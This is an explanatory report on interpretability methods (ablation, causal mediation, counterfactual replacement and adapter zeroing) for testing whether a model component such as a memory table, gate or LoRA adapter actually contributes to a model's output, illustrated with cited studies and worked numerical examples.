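# How to tell whether a part of an AI model does the job it was built for

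## What it means for a part of a model to be used

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which are set by an automatic training process. Engineers choose the network's overall design and often add a part for a stated purpose. Suppose a team wants a language model to know more facts, so they add a memory table, which is a large store of vectors (lists of numbers) that the model looks up as it reads. The finished model does well on factual questions, but its score stays the same when the team deletes the table and asks the questions again. The facts must have come from somewhere else, so the good score was not evidence that the table supplied them. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) reports a similar real case, in which deleting a table of 1.77 billion parameters barely changed the model's predictions.

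In this report, a component is any separable part of a model or of the system around it, such as a module, a set of added weights, a block of layers that runs repeatedly, a retrieved document, or a stretch of written reasoning. Its designed function is the job its designers say it does. A bypass is another route by which the model reaches the same answer without the component. A vestigial component is still present but no longer contributes to the output by its designed function. Such a component wastes memory and computing time, and it can also undermine a safety argument. For example, someone who checks a model's written reasoning for bad intentions assumes that the model's answer depends on that reasoning.

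### How the parts fit together

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the vector that stands for a token at a given point in the stack is its hidden state. A layer does not replace the hidden state. It computes something from it and adds the result, so the hidden state works as a running total, the residual stream. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, write the step from one layer to the next as

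$$\tilde r_\ell = r_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(\mathrm{LN}_1(r_\ell)), \qquad r_{\ell+1} = \tilde r_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(\mathrm{LN}_2(\tilde r_\ell)),$$

where $r_\ell$ is the stream on entering layer $\ell$ and LN rescales a vector to a standard size. Attn is attention, the operation that moves information between tokens. For each token it computes a set of weights over the tokens so far, then adds up vectors made from those tokens in proportion to the weights. MLP, a small network in its own right, works on one token at a time. After the last layer the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token.

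An added component usually writes into the same total. A memory table, for instance, may add the vector it looks up, multiplied by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes afresh for each token. Addition makes a component easy to attach, but also easy for the rest of the network to do without, because other layers can add the same information to the total and later layers need not respond to what the component wrote.

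Gradient descent sets the parameters' values. A loss function measures how badly the model did on a batch of examples. In pretraining, which uses large amounts of text, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Gradient descent works out which way a small change to each parameter would lower the loss, takes a small step that way, and repeats this many thousands of times. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Reinforcement learning on outcomes needs no example text. The model writes its own attempts, a checker scores the final answers, and training makes every token in the better-scoring attempts more probable.

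### Why training can leave a part idle

The loss does not measure whether a component does the job its designers intended, so gradient descent can lower the loss without making the component do that job. If the ordinary layers learn a task sooner than the new component does, little error remains for the component to correct.

*Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) makes this precise for one kind of component, a hidden variable $z$ that the model samples before it answers and that should encode its strategy. The standard training objective for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ splits into two terms. The first, $-\log p(y \mid x)$, depends only on how well the model predicts the response from the prompt. The second measures the mismatch between two distributions over $z$, and it can be zero even when $z$ carries no information. So a model that doesn't use $z$ can still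 reach the best possible value of the objective, provided the rest of the network is strong enough to match the original model on its own. Training also starts close to this solution.

The problem is older than current language models. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes it as posterior collapse. Text models with a hidden variable tended to ignore it and become plain language models, because they could already predict each word well enough from the words before it. One remedy was to build models that could not condition on the whole preceding text.

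A component that is barely used early in training can also stay that way. If a component adds $g\,m$ to the stream, with gate $g$ and content $m$, then the training signal that reaches $m$ through this path is the signal at the stream multiplied by $g$. A gate of 0.001 passes on a thousandth of the signal, so the content hardly improves, and training then does little to open the gate. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) reports a similar problem in a network that learns to solve visual puzzles. Once the information in one of the network's internal codes fell to zero during training, that code never recovered. The paper's explanation, offered as a belief rather than a result, is that a code with no information gives the later parts of the network nothing to learn from.

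When reinforcement learning rewards outcomes, a sentence of reasoning that contributed nothing still becomes more likely if it happened to come before a right answer. Unless training also penalizes length, nothing in it removes such sentences.

A model will come to rely on a component that offers the quickest way to a lower loss, and may then fail badly without it, so unused components are not necessarily the norm. But an engineer cannot tell from the design whether the trained model uses a component. Song, Sun and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification*. They tested a medical image classifier with several well-motivated additions and concluded that a plausible rationale does not establish that an addition improves the trained system.

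### Five findings behind "not used"

A model that answers questions about capital cities might have a memory table meant to hold the capitals. "The model doesn't use the table" could then mean any of five things, which call for different responses.

The table may have no effect. If its gate is set to zero, for example, every answer stays the same whether the table is full, empty or scrambled. The gate in Song and colleagues' classifier had almost no effect. It blended the outputs of two internal paths according to how reliable one of them seemed. When they forced the gate fully one way and then fully the other, the predicted class differed for only 1.0% of images, because the two paths had learned nearly the same thing.

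A backup looks like an idle part until the main route fails. If both the table and a middle layer hold "Paris", deleting the table alone changes nothing, but deleting it after removing the middle layer loses the answer. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests for this difference by measuring the effect of removing a part from the intact model, measuring it again after removing the main route, and checking whether the effect grew. Removing an irrelevant part has little effect either time.

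A model can depend on a component's presence without using its content. Suppose the later layers work properly only when they receive a vector of roughly the usual size from the table. Removing the vector would make the answers much worse, but replacing the row for France with the row for Peru would still yield "Paris". *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in a model that generates pictures token by token. The model's memory module, Engram, looks up vectors by the last few tokens. Switching it off raised FID, a measure of distance from real images (lower is better), from 4.89 to 115. But look-ups based on a different class of picture disturbed the model's predictions no more than look-ups based on the same class.

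A component may also do a job its designers never intended. For example, the table of capitals might have come to carry the language of the question, so that swapping its content changes "Lisbon" to "Lisboa". Engram is arguably another example. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) presents it as a way to separate the storage of fixed patterns from computation. But Wang and colleagues conclude that in their image model it supplies a general expectation about which local patterns are common, because scrambling the whole trained table badly hurt performance even though the choice of entry mattered little.

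Finally, a component can help during training and add little when the model runs. For example, the table might get the capitals right early in training, before the ordinary layers learn them too. Deleting it at the end would then lower accuracy by only a point or two. Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory*, studied a small network that had to recall paired items from a noisy sequence. An extra step evened out the contents of the network's memory at each read. With the step, 9 of 16 training runs solved the task, against 3 of 16 without it. After he removed the step, 7 of the 9 successful networks still solved the task, though average accuracy fell from 97% to 88%. When he instead faded the step out during the last part of training, 12 of 16 runs ended as standard networks with at least 95% accuracy.

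The course of training can determine which of these findings applies. *Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers* (2026) compares small transformers that learn a similar recall task with the help of a gated component. Without intervention, training produced a model that did well with the gate open but got about 9% right with it shut. Fading the gate to zero partway through training produced a model that got about 75% right with it shut. A model trained with the gate shut from the start also stayed near 9%, so the faded model needed the component to learn the task but not to perform it. An engineer who saw only the faded model might leave the component out of the next training run, and the resulting model would fail to learn the task.

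### Necessity, sufficiency and dependence on content

Asking three separate questions clears up much of the confusion: whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, whether it is sufficient, and whether the output depends on its content. Roughly, researchers test necessity by deleting the component, sufficiency by restoring it in a disrupted model, and dependence on content by swapping that content.

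A component can be necessary without being sufficient. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention operation in the first layer combines the two words, and a single neuron in the next layer turns the combination into the answer. Disrupting the words, the attention operation or the neuron removes the answer, so all of them are necessary. But in a run on random words, restoring the neuron's output alone brings "Prize" back, while restoring the attention operation's output alone does not.

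The reverse happens when components duplicate one another. Suppose a model answers yes when a total is above zero and no when it is below, and two components each add +3 on question A and −1 on question B. The totals are 6 and −2. Copying one component's +3 from A into B raises the total on B to 2, which flips the answer to yes. Deleting that component instead leaves totals of 3 on A and −1 on B, so neither answer changes. Either component is therefore sufficient to flip the answer, but neither is necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves that this can happen in any additive model of this kind with two or more such components. Copying changes the total by the difference between the component's two values, while deletion changes it by the value itself. The size of one change doesn't limit the size of the other, so a researcher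 who ran only one of the tests could badly overrate or underrate the component.

A stricter test of sufficiency removes everything except the candidate components and checks whether they reproduce the behaviour by themselves. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a model of protein sequences, uses this test. It is much harder to pass than a test that restores one component in an otherwise complete model, where every later layer can contribute to the behaviour.

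Deleting a part of a model reveals little about whether the model uses the specific content of that part's output. Guo and colleagues gave the small language model GPT-2 the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", which it completes correctly with "Yahoo". They then replaced the output of the first layer's MLP with its output from an unrelated prompt about a carnival in Cologne, and "Yahoo" fell from first place to 95th among the possible next tokens. Across many such factual prompts, this MLP ranked between 9th and 13th of 24 components on three standard measures of importance. It ranked first when the components were compared by how much more harm the wrong content did than no content.

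Even when swapping a part's content clearly changes the output, the change alone doesn't show how the rest of the model uses that content. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes of a swap. Suppose one part of a model sends the name "Jeff" to a second part, which looks up Jeff's location, and a researcher replaces that message with one from another input, about Bill. If the model still outputs Jeff's location, the message had no influence. If it outputs the answer that belonged to the other input, the second part merely relayed what it was sent. If it outputs Bill's location according to the second part's own records, the model combined the new name with information it already held, which is the result a designer would hope for.

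### What scores, attention weights and readable values leave open

A good score shows that the whole system works, but the system may succeed by bypassing the component in question. Comparing scores with and without the component can also miss its effect, because trials it rescues can cancel out trials it spoils. *Beyond Success Rate* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared robot-control systems trial by trial. In a task that required the robot to remember a colour, the study altered the stored numbers by the smallest step the computer can represent. This change, together with the procedure for inserting it, reversed the outcome of 11.9% of trials, while exact repeats reversed none. Replacing a record with one that held a different fact had no clear additional effect over replacing it with one that held the same fact. The robot's behaviour was therefore sensitive to its memory,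 but there was no sign that it depended on the remembered fact. However, the robot performed near chance on this task, so a modest effect of the fact could have gone unnoticed.

Attention weights show how much of each token's vector goes into a sum, but not what the vector contains or whether later layers use it. A vector with a small weight can therefore affect the output more than one with a large weight that no later layer uses. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports attention operations that gave more weight to formatting tokens, although the operations' effect on the output came mainly from the tokens with content.

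Researchers often train a probe, a simple separate program that predicts some fact from a model's hidden states. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. Aquino-Michaels decoded the memories of networks that had failed his recall task with about 3% accuracy, no better than chance. He recovered roughly half of the stored pairs, while a control that used the wrong keys recovered about 5%. The failed networks had stored much of what they needed but had not learned to read it out.

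In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) treat this step from "decodable" to "used" as one of several common gaps between evidence and claim. They examined 186 claims in 50 papers about the insides of models and judged that around half could be read as stronger than their methods support. One common pattern was to describe a probe's results with a verb that can imply a causal role, which a probe alone cannot establish.

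## Ablation, causal mediation and counterfactual replacement

To find out whether a model uses a component, a researcher has to change the component and watch the output. Ablation deletes the component's content, causal mediation restores it, and counterfactual replacement swaps it for other content. These tests often give conflicting results for the same component, and the pattern of conflicts helps to show what the component does.

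### Three circuits with identical scores

Suppose that three small models each name the capital of a country. When the question is about France, two signals reach the last step of each model. The direct signal $q$ comes from the question through the ordinary layers. The table signal $m$ comes from the component under test, a memory table in which the model looks up the same question. Both signals carry "Paris", and the models differ only in how the last step turns them into an answer $y$:

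$$y_1 = m, \qquad y_2 = \begin{cases} q & \text{if } q \neq 0 \\ m & \text{if } q = 0 \end{cases}, \qquad y_3 = \begin{cases} q & \text{if } m \neq 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } m = 0 \end{cases}$$

In the first model, the table is the only route to the answer. In the second, the table is a backup that the last step reads only when the direct signal is blank. In the third, the last step needs some signal from the table, but the signal's content does not affect the answer. All three models answer every question correctly.

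### Ablation

An ablation overwrites the component's value and measures the change in behaviour. If $M(x)$ is a measure of the behaviour on input $x$, such as the probability of the right answer, the effect is

$$\Delta(x) = M(x) - M\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(C = \tilde c)\big),$$

averaged over many inputs. The notation $\mathrm{do}(C = \tilde c)$ means that the researcher sets component $C$ to the value $\tilde c$ by hand and lets the rest of the model run as usual. Zero ablation sets $\tilde c$ to 0. Mean ablation uses the component's average value over a set of inputs. Resample ablation uses the value that the component takes on some other input, drawn at random.

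On the question about France, zeroing the table's signal breaks the first and third models but not the second. This result alone would wrongly suggest that the third model, like the first, gets the capital from the table. Mean ablation distinguishes the two by replacing the signal with the average of the signals for all capitals. That average doesn't identify any one city, so the first model still fails, but the third still answers "Paris" as long as the average is not zero.

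The third model's failure under zero ablation illustrates a wider problem. If a component never outputs zero in training, the layers after it have not been trained to handle zero, and the damage may come more from the unfamiliar value than from the loss of information. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, warns that zero ablation takes a model outside its normal range by construction. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, regards it as generally unprincipled, except for units whose resting value is zero. The mean can also be a value that never occurs. If the values of two neurons always lie on a circle, for instance, their average is the centre, which is not on the circle. Resampling avoids this for the component itself, although the combination of its value with the rest of the run may still be new to the model.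 It also adds noise, because each donor input has its own peculiarities, so researchers average over several.

All these versions leave the model's parameters alone. Such a fixed-checkpoint ablation tests whether one particular trained model relies on the component. A retrained ablation tests whether the design needs it, by comparing the scores $S$ of two separately trained models:

$$\Delta_{\text{retrained}} = S(\text{trained with } C) - S(\text{trained without } C).$$

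Either effect can be large while the other is small. The first model would fail if someone deleted its table, but a new model trained without a table might learn the capitals in its ordinary layers and score just as well. Aquino-Michaels found the reverse with a memory step. Having the step during training made networks much more likely to succeed, but most of the successful networks could work without it afterward.

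How many parts the researcher removes at once also matters. In *SkillRep*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied a search system that finds written instructions for AI agents. They measured how four add-on modules affected a 100-point ranking score by adding each one alone to the basic system, then removing each one alone from the complete system. The separate gains sum to 15.33 points and the separate losses to 11.69, while adding all four together raised the score by 13.15. The modules' functions partly overlapped, so each appeared more useful alone than alongside the others. For example, adding only the module that expanded the stored documents raised the score by 3.10 points, while removing it from the complete system lowered the score by 1.07.

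The shortfall can be much larger. Parajuli, Dahal and Dahal (2026), in *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image—label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley*, made four additions to a model that maps land use from satellite images. The effects of removing each one alone added up to less than half of the improvement from all four together. The study used a single random seed, so chance may account for part of the shortfall.

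### Causal mediation

Mediation analysis is older than its use on neural networks. Mueller traces the underlying idea to David Hume, who in 1748 described a cause as something without which the effect would not have existed, and to the philosopher David Lewis, who formalised it in 1973. James Robins and Sander Greenland in 1992, and Judea Pearl in 2001, worked out how to divide an effect into a direct part and a part that passes through another variable, the mediator. For example, a drug might prevent strokes partly by lowering blood pressure. The indirect effect is the change in strokes if patients went without the drug but had the blood pressure it would have given them. Researchers can run this kind of experiment on a neural network, though not on a patient, because they can set any of the network's internal values directly.

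Vig and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought Pearl's definitions to language models in order to study gender bias. Take a prompt $u$ such as "The nurse said that", and let $y$ be the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". The intervention, set-gender, changes "nurse" to "man". To find how much of its effect passes through a component $z$, the researcher leaves the prompt unchanged but gives $z$ the value that it takes on the edited prompt:

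$$\mathrm{NIE} = \mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\frac{y_{\text{null},\,z_{\text{set-gender}}(u)}(u)}{y_{\text{null}}(u)} - 1\right].$$

Here "null" stands for the unedited prompt and $\mathbb{E}_u$ for the average over prompts. If the ratio were 0.2 on the original prompt and 0.3 with the borrowed value, the natural indirect effect would be 0.5, a rise of 50%. To measure the natural direct effect, the researcher instead edits the prompt and holds $z$ at its original value.

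A common variant measures whether restoring a component's original value also restores the right answer. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the original input and saves its internal values. In the corrupted run, the researcher changes the input so that the model no longer gives the right answer. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted input again, but the researcher replaces the component's value with the one saved from the clean run. If the right answer returns, the component carried enough information to restore it.

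Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, score the result with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

It is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical, and it grows quickly when $Q$ gives a low probability to something that $P$ makes likely. The indirect effect compares how far the patched and corrupted runs lie from the clean one:

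$$\mathrm{IE} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{patched}})}{\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{corrupted}})}.$$

A value of 1 means full recovery, 0 means none, and a negative value means the patch made things worse. For answers of several tokens, Aswal and colleagues average each divergence over the tokens and skip fixed phrases such as "The answer is".

Suppose the clean run gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Lima" 0.1, and the corrupted run reverses these. The divergence between them is $0.9 \ln 9 + 0.1 \ln \tfrac19 \approx 1.76$. If the patched run gives "Paris" 0.6 and "Lima" 0.4, its divergence from the clean run is about 0.23, so the indirect effect is $1 - 0.23/1.76 \approx 0.87$. "Paris" has regained only five-eighths of the probability it lost, but the score is higher because KL divergence is much larger for a confident mistake than for an uncertain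 prediction. An indirect effect of 0.87 therefore does not mean that patching restores 87% of the right answers.

The result also depends on how the researcher corrupts the input. In the invented models, blanking the question blanks both signals, since the table has nothing to look up. If the researcher then restores the table's "Paris", the first model answers correctly again. So does the second, because its last step uses the table as a backup when the direct signal is blank. The third still gives no answer, because it needs the direct signal. If the researcher instead replaces the question with one about Peru, both signals carry "Lima". Restoring the table's "Paris" then corrects the first model, but the second answers "Lima", because its direct signal isn't blank and so it doesn't use the table. The same backup would score close to 1 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

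A corrupted input reveals only the components that handle what changed from the original input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in values from the same sentence in Italian finds where the model handles the language, while patching in values from a sentence about the Louvre finds where it handles the landmark. The corruption must also stop the model from answering correctly. Some researchers add random noise to the input instead of choosing a second prompt, but a model can still recover the right answer if the noise is slightly weaker than in the original method. The denominator of the indirect effect then shrinks towards zero, and the ratio means little.

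### Counterfactual replacement

Counterfactual replacement uses two inputs, a recipient and a donor, that the model answers correctly but differently. The researcher saves the component's content while the model processes the donor, inserts it while the model processes the recipient, and records the output. The procedure is the same as a resample ablation with a chosen donor, but the researcher counts only the particular change that the component's designed function implies, rather than any damage to the output.

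If $r_i$ is the recipient in pair $i$, $d_i$ the donor and $c(d_i)$ the donor's content, the share of outputs that come out as predicted is

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\,\hat y\big(r_i \mid \mathrm{do}(C = c(d_i))\big) = y^*_i\,\Big],$$

where $\hat y$ is the model's answer, $y^*_i$ the predicted answer, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. For a component that should carry the whole answer, $y^*_i$ is the donor's answer. For one that should carry only part of it, the researcher works out the answer from an explicit hypothesis about how the parts fit together. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, call this score interchange intervention accuracy.

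Putting Peru's entry into the table when the question is about France changes only the first model's answer, which becomes "Lima". The table below shows the results for all three models.

| What the researcher does | Only route | Backup | Content ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about France | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| Sets the table's signal to zero | no answer | Paris | no answer |
| Swaps in the table's signal for Peru | Lima | Paris | Paris |
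| Blanks the question, then restores the table's "Paris" | Paris | Paris | no answer |
| Asks about Peru, then restores the table's "Paris" | Paris | Lima | Lima |

Zeroing and swapping together distinguish the first model from the third. But the backup gives the same results on both tests as a table that does nothing, and only blanking the question reveals the difference.

A swap can also disturb a model simply because the inserted values don't fit the rest of the run. To check for this, researchers can try a second donor with the same answer as the recipient, such as a differently worded question about France. If both donors do equal damage, the damage has nothing to do with the fact. Luo and colleagues used this comparison on their robots' memory. The donor may still differ from the recipient in more than the intended fact. If the question about Peru is in Spanish and the one about France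 is in English, a change in the output could come from the language.

### Later layers that repair the damage

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Hydra Effect* that ablating one part of a model may change how the rest behaves, although ablation assumes that it doesn't. They gave a 7-billion-parameter language model 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport a certain player played. For each prompt, they measured how much a layer contributed to the logit (the score a token has before the model converts scores into probabilities) of the model's top answer.

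They compared two quantities. The total effect of changing a layer's output from $z$ to $z'$ lets all later layers react, while the direct effect holds every other part $R$ of the model at its original value $r$:

$$\mathrm{TE} = Y\big(\mathrm{do}(Z = z')\big) - Y, \qquad \mathrm{DE} = Y\big(\mathrm{do}(Z = z',\, R = r)\big) - Y.$$

McGrath and colleagues found that deleting a layer usually did less harm than losing its direct effect alone would, even though later layers also lost an input they might need. After they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer increased its own contribution to the same answer. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, deleting a layer that adds 10 to the right answer's logit would lower the logit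 by only about 3.

McGrath and colleagues found such repair in a model trained without dropout, a method that switches off parts of a network at random during training. An earlier study had suggested that dropout causes the repair. McGrath and colleagues conjecture instead that training sometimes breaks parts of the network by accident and so rewards robustness.

Some of what looks like repair may be ordinary behaviour. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in unmodified models. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In 5 of 7 model families, neighbouring layers partly cancelled each other, with similarities averaging about −0.2 and reaching −0.4. Layers further apart showed no such pattern. When the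 researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match. So if the next layer normally cancels part of a layer's output, deleting that layer also removes the correction, and the measured loss is smaller than the layer's own output would suggest.

Repair makes a component look less important than it is in the intact model, but the compensation is usually incomplete, so ablation still shows some effect. A researcher can check for repair by recording how later layers change after the ablation, as McGrath and colleagues did.

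### Patches that open a new route

Replacement can err in the opposite direction and make a part look used when it is not. This can happen when a researcher swaps only one feature inside a component. The usual method picks a direction $v$, a vector of length one, and changes only how far the component's value points along it. Patching from input $A$ into input $B$ gives

$$\mathrm{act}_B^{\text{patched}} = \mathrm{act}_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v,$$

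where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the lengths of the two values along $v$. Researchers often let an optimiser search for the direction that changes the output most.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the danger with a tiny network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three internal units with values $(x, 0, x)$. The output adds twice the second unit to the third and ignores the first, which gives $0 + x = x$. The first unit varies with $x$ but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always 0. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction halfway between these two units changes the values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The output now matches the input of 5 because the patch transferred variation from the first unit to the second,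 although neither unit carries the number to the output in normal use.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2. The model had to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the right answer is "Mary". They swapped internal values between sentences that named the two people in opposite orders, and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the right name. Swapping the whole inner state of one MLP increased the preference by 8%, but swapping only a single optimised direction within that state reduced it by 46.7%. When they first removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights discard, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Swapping a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% after the same removal.

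Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They point out that the MLP patch changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues prefer the graded measure, because several components that each shift the preference by half could together change the answer. Wu and colleagues also apply the check to the third unit of the tiny network, which does carry the number. Without the discarded part, the patched output is 1.8 instead of 5, so a genuine route fails the check too. But this happens only if the shortened direction isn't rescaled. If it is rescaled to length one, the genuine and misleading directions both give 5, so this example doesn't establish whether the check works.

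It is safer to test a whole component before testing a slice of it. If replacing the whole component doesn't change the model's answer but replacing a slice does, the slice result alone is poor evidence that the model normally uses the component.

### Causes that cover for each other

Mueller uses an example from philosophy to explain why tests of single components miss some causes. In overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so removing one rock at a time reveals no cause. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have hit the bottle only if hers had missed. The backup table and the layer that compensates after an ablation are both cases of preemption.

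Deletion finds parts that are all needed, and restoration finds parts that can each do the job alone, so using both tests finds causes that one alone would miss. More generally, Mueller advises injecting a component's content where it is normally absent, as well as ablating it where it is present.

The other remedy is to test components in groups, but the number of combinations grows so fast that twenty components already form more than a million. For preemption, researchers can instead start from a part they know to be important and use the before-and-after comparison from *Conditional Co-Ablation*. For true overdetermination, there is no known part to start from. However, Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, where several causes usually add up and each has a measurable effect.

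Aswal and colleagues draw a related conclusion about models that reason in continuous thoughts. Even if accuracy holds up after a component is removed, the component may have influenced the answer when it was present, because the model may compute the answer in a different way without it.

Effects don't always pass along a causal chain, either. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the boulder did not save the hiker's life. Likewise, a memory table may change a later layer, and that layer may change the answer, even though the table does not change the answer. Testing a claim about the output therefore requires measuring the output.

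### What it takes to show "no loss"

When an ablation seems not to reduce performance, researchers still have to ask whether the comparison was fair, whether chance could explain the result, and how small a loss counts as none. Song and colleagues addressed all three questions in their ultrasound audit. Their full classifier had an attention stage, four specialised paths with a router to choose among them, a shared path, and a gate that blended the results. They measured performance mainly with macro-F1, an accuracy score between 0 and 1 that gives every class equal weight.

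Removing parts from a model usually makes it smaller, so a drop in its score may only reflect its size. Song and colleagues therefore built a control of similar size by replacing the whole apparatus with one ordinary block, wide enough to give the model 2.41 million parameters, compared with 2.44 million in the full design. Others used a plain transformer as the same kind of control to test the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a puzzle-solving network.

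They also trained every design ten times, using the same ten seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training) for each. On the main dataset, the six designs' average scores were between 0.778 and 0.790, while the full design's scores had a standard deviation of 0.017 across seeds. A single run per design could therefore have produced almost any ranking. Because the seeds matched, the researchers could subtract one design's score from another's for each seed and study the ten differences.

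Before comparing the results, they set a margin. They would tolerate a loss of at most 0.01 in macro-F1. From the average difference $\bar d$ and the standard deviation $s_d$ of the ten differences, they computed a 90% interval,

$$\bar d \pm 1.83\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{10}}.$$

A simpler design passed if the whole interval lay above −0.01 and counted as inferior if the whole interval lay below −0.01. If the interval included −0.01, the result was inconclusive.

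One simpler design kept the router and the specialised paths but dropped the attention stage, the shared path, the gate and an auxiliary uncertainty estimator. After retraining, it scored 0.0055 lower on average than the full design, with an interval from −0.0145 to +0.0036. The verdict was inconclusive because the interval includes losses larger than 0.01. Many studies would have reported no significant difference, because the interval also includes zero. If the average and the spread stayed the same, the simpler design would need about 35 seeds to pass. The same interval also gives no firm evidence that the full design's extra parts help.

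The fixed-checkpoint test described earlier, which forced the gate one way and then the other, gave a clearer result on a narrower question. In the three trained copies that Song and colleagues tested, average macro-F1 stayed between 0.786 and 0.788 regardless of the gate's setting. The retrained comparison cannot confirm this for the gate alone because it removed several parts together.

Finally, a component may matter for something the main score doesn't measure. The matched control, trained with a standard loss, did well on calibrated loss, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its results. It was worse than the full design at detecting that fetal scans, which were absent from training, did not belong to any of its classes. The possible drop exceeded the limit that Song and colleagues had set, so they ruled out the control as a safe replacement for that purpose. With lung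 scans and the second dataset, the possible drop stayed within the limit.

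## Adapters: finding which added weights carry the new behaviour

An adapter is a small set of new weights that engineers add to a finished model and train while the original weights stay fixed. It is designed to carry whatever the fine-tuning teaches, such as a new subject or a new way of answering. Adapters suit ablation better than most components because removing an entire adapter restores the original model, which already worked.

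### How low-rank adapters work

The best-known kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Much of the work in a transformer consists of multiplying vectors by matrices of weights. In attention, the query and key matrices determine how much weight each token gets, the value matrix makes the vectors that attention adds up, and an output matrix prepares the sum for the residual stream. An MLP has matrices of its own, the last of which, the down-projection, writes to the stream. LoRA freezes an original matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin ones. In the notation of Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Adapter Placement*,

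$$W = W_0 + s\,BA, \qquad s = \alpha / r,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling number. The rank $r$ is usually small. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Training starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so at first the adapter has no effect. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix, the first training signals are

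$$\nabla_A = 0, \qquad \nabla_B = s\,G A^{\top}.$$

Training therefore updates $B$ first. It can update $A$ once $B$ is no longer zero, so a LoRA adapter does not get stuck the way a component behind a nearly closed gate can.

Setting $B$ back to zero after training restores $W_0$ exactly. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes how to test a range of layers by setting $B$ to zero in every adapted matrix in the range, leaving everything else unchanged, measuring the result, and restoring the trained values before the next test. Removing all the adapters leaves the original model, which learned to work without them. But removing half of them leaves a mixture of old and new weights that no training run produced, and the remaining adapters learned their values alongside the removed ones.

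### Large updates that do little

Ablation is needed even when the sizes of the updates are known, because a large update can have little effect on the model's behaviour. Size is usually measured by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, but an update's effect also depends on the inputs that reach it. Suppose a layer's inputs are always of the form $(x, 0)$. An update of $(0, 100)$ has a norm of 100 and adds nothing to the output, while an update of $(2, 0)$ has a norm of 2 and adds $2x$. Even an update that changes a layer's output may have no further effect if later layers don't respond to the change.

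Suri, Baskar and Manocha (2026), in *FRAMES2LORA*, found a mismatch of this kind in a system for describing videos. A separate network processes a video once and produces a LoRA adapter for it. A frozen model then answers questions about the video with the adapter attached and no frames in its input, so anything it gets right about that video has to come through the adapter. The researchers zeroed the adapter one layer at a time and measured the change in the probability of a reference description. Removing relatively large updates in some early layers hardly changed this probability, while removing the updates in several later layers reduced it more. Single-layer removal can miss the contribution of early layers that compensate for one another, but the result still shows that the size of an update is not evidence that the model uses it.

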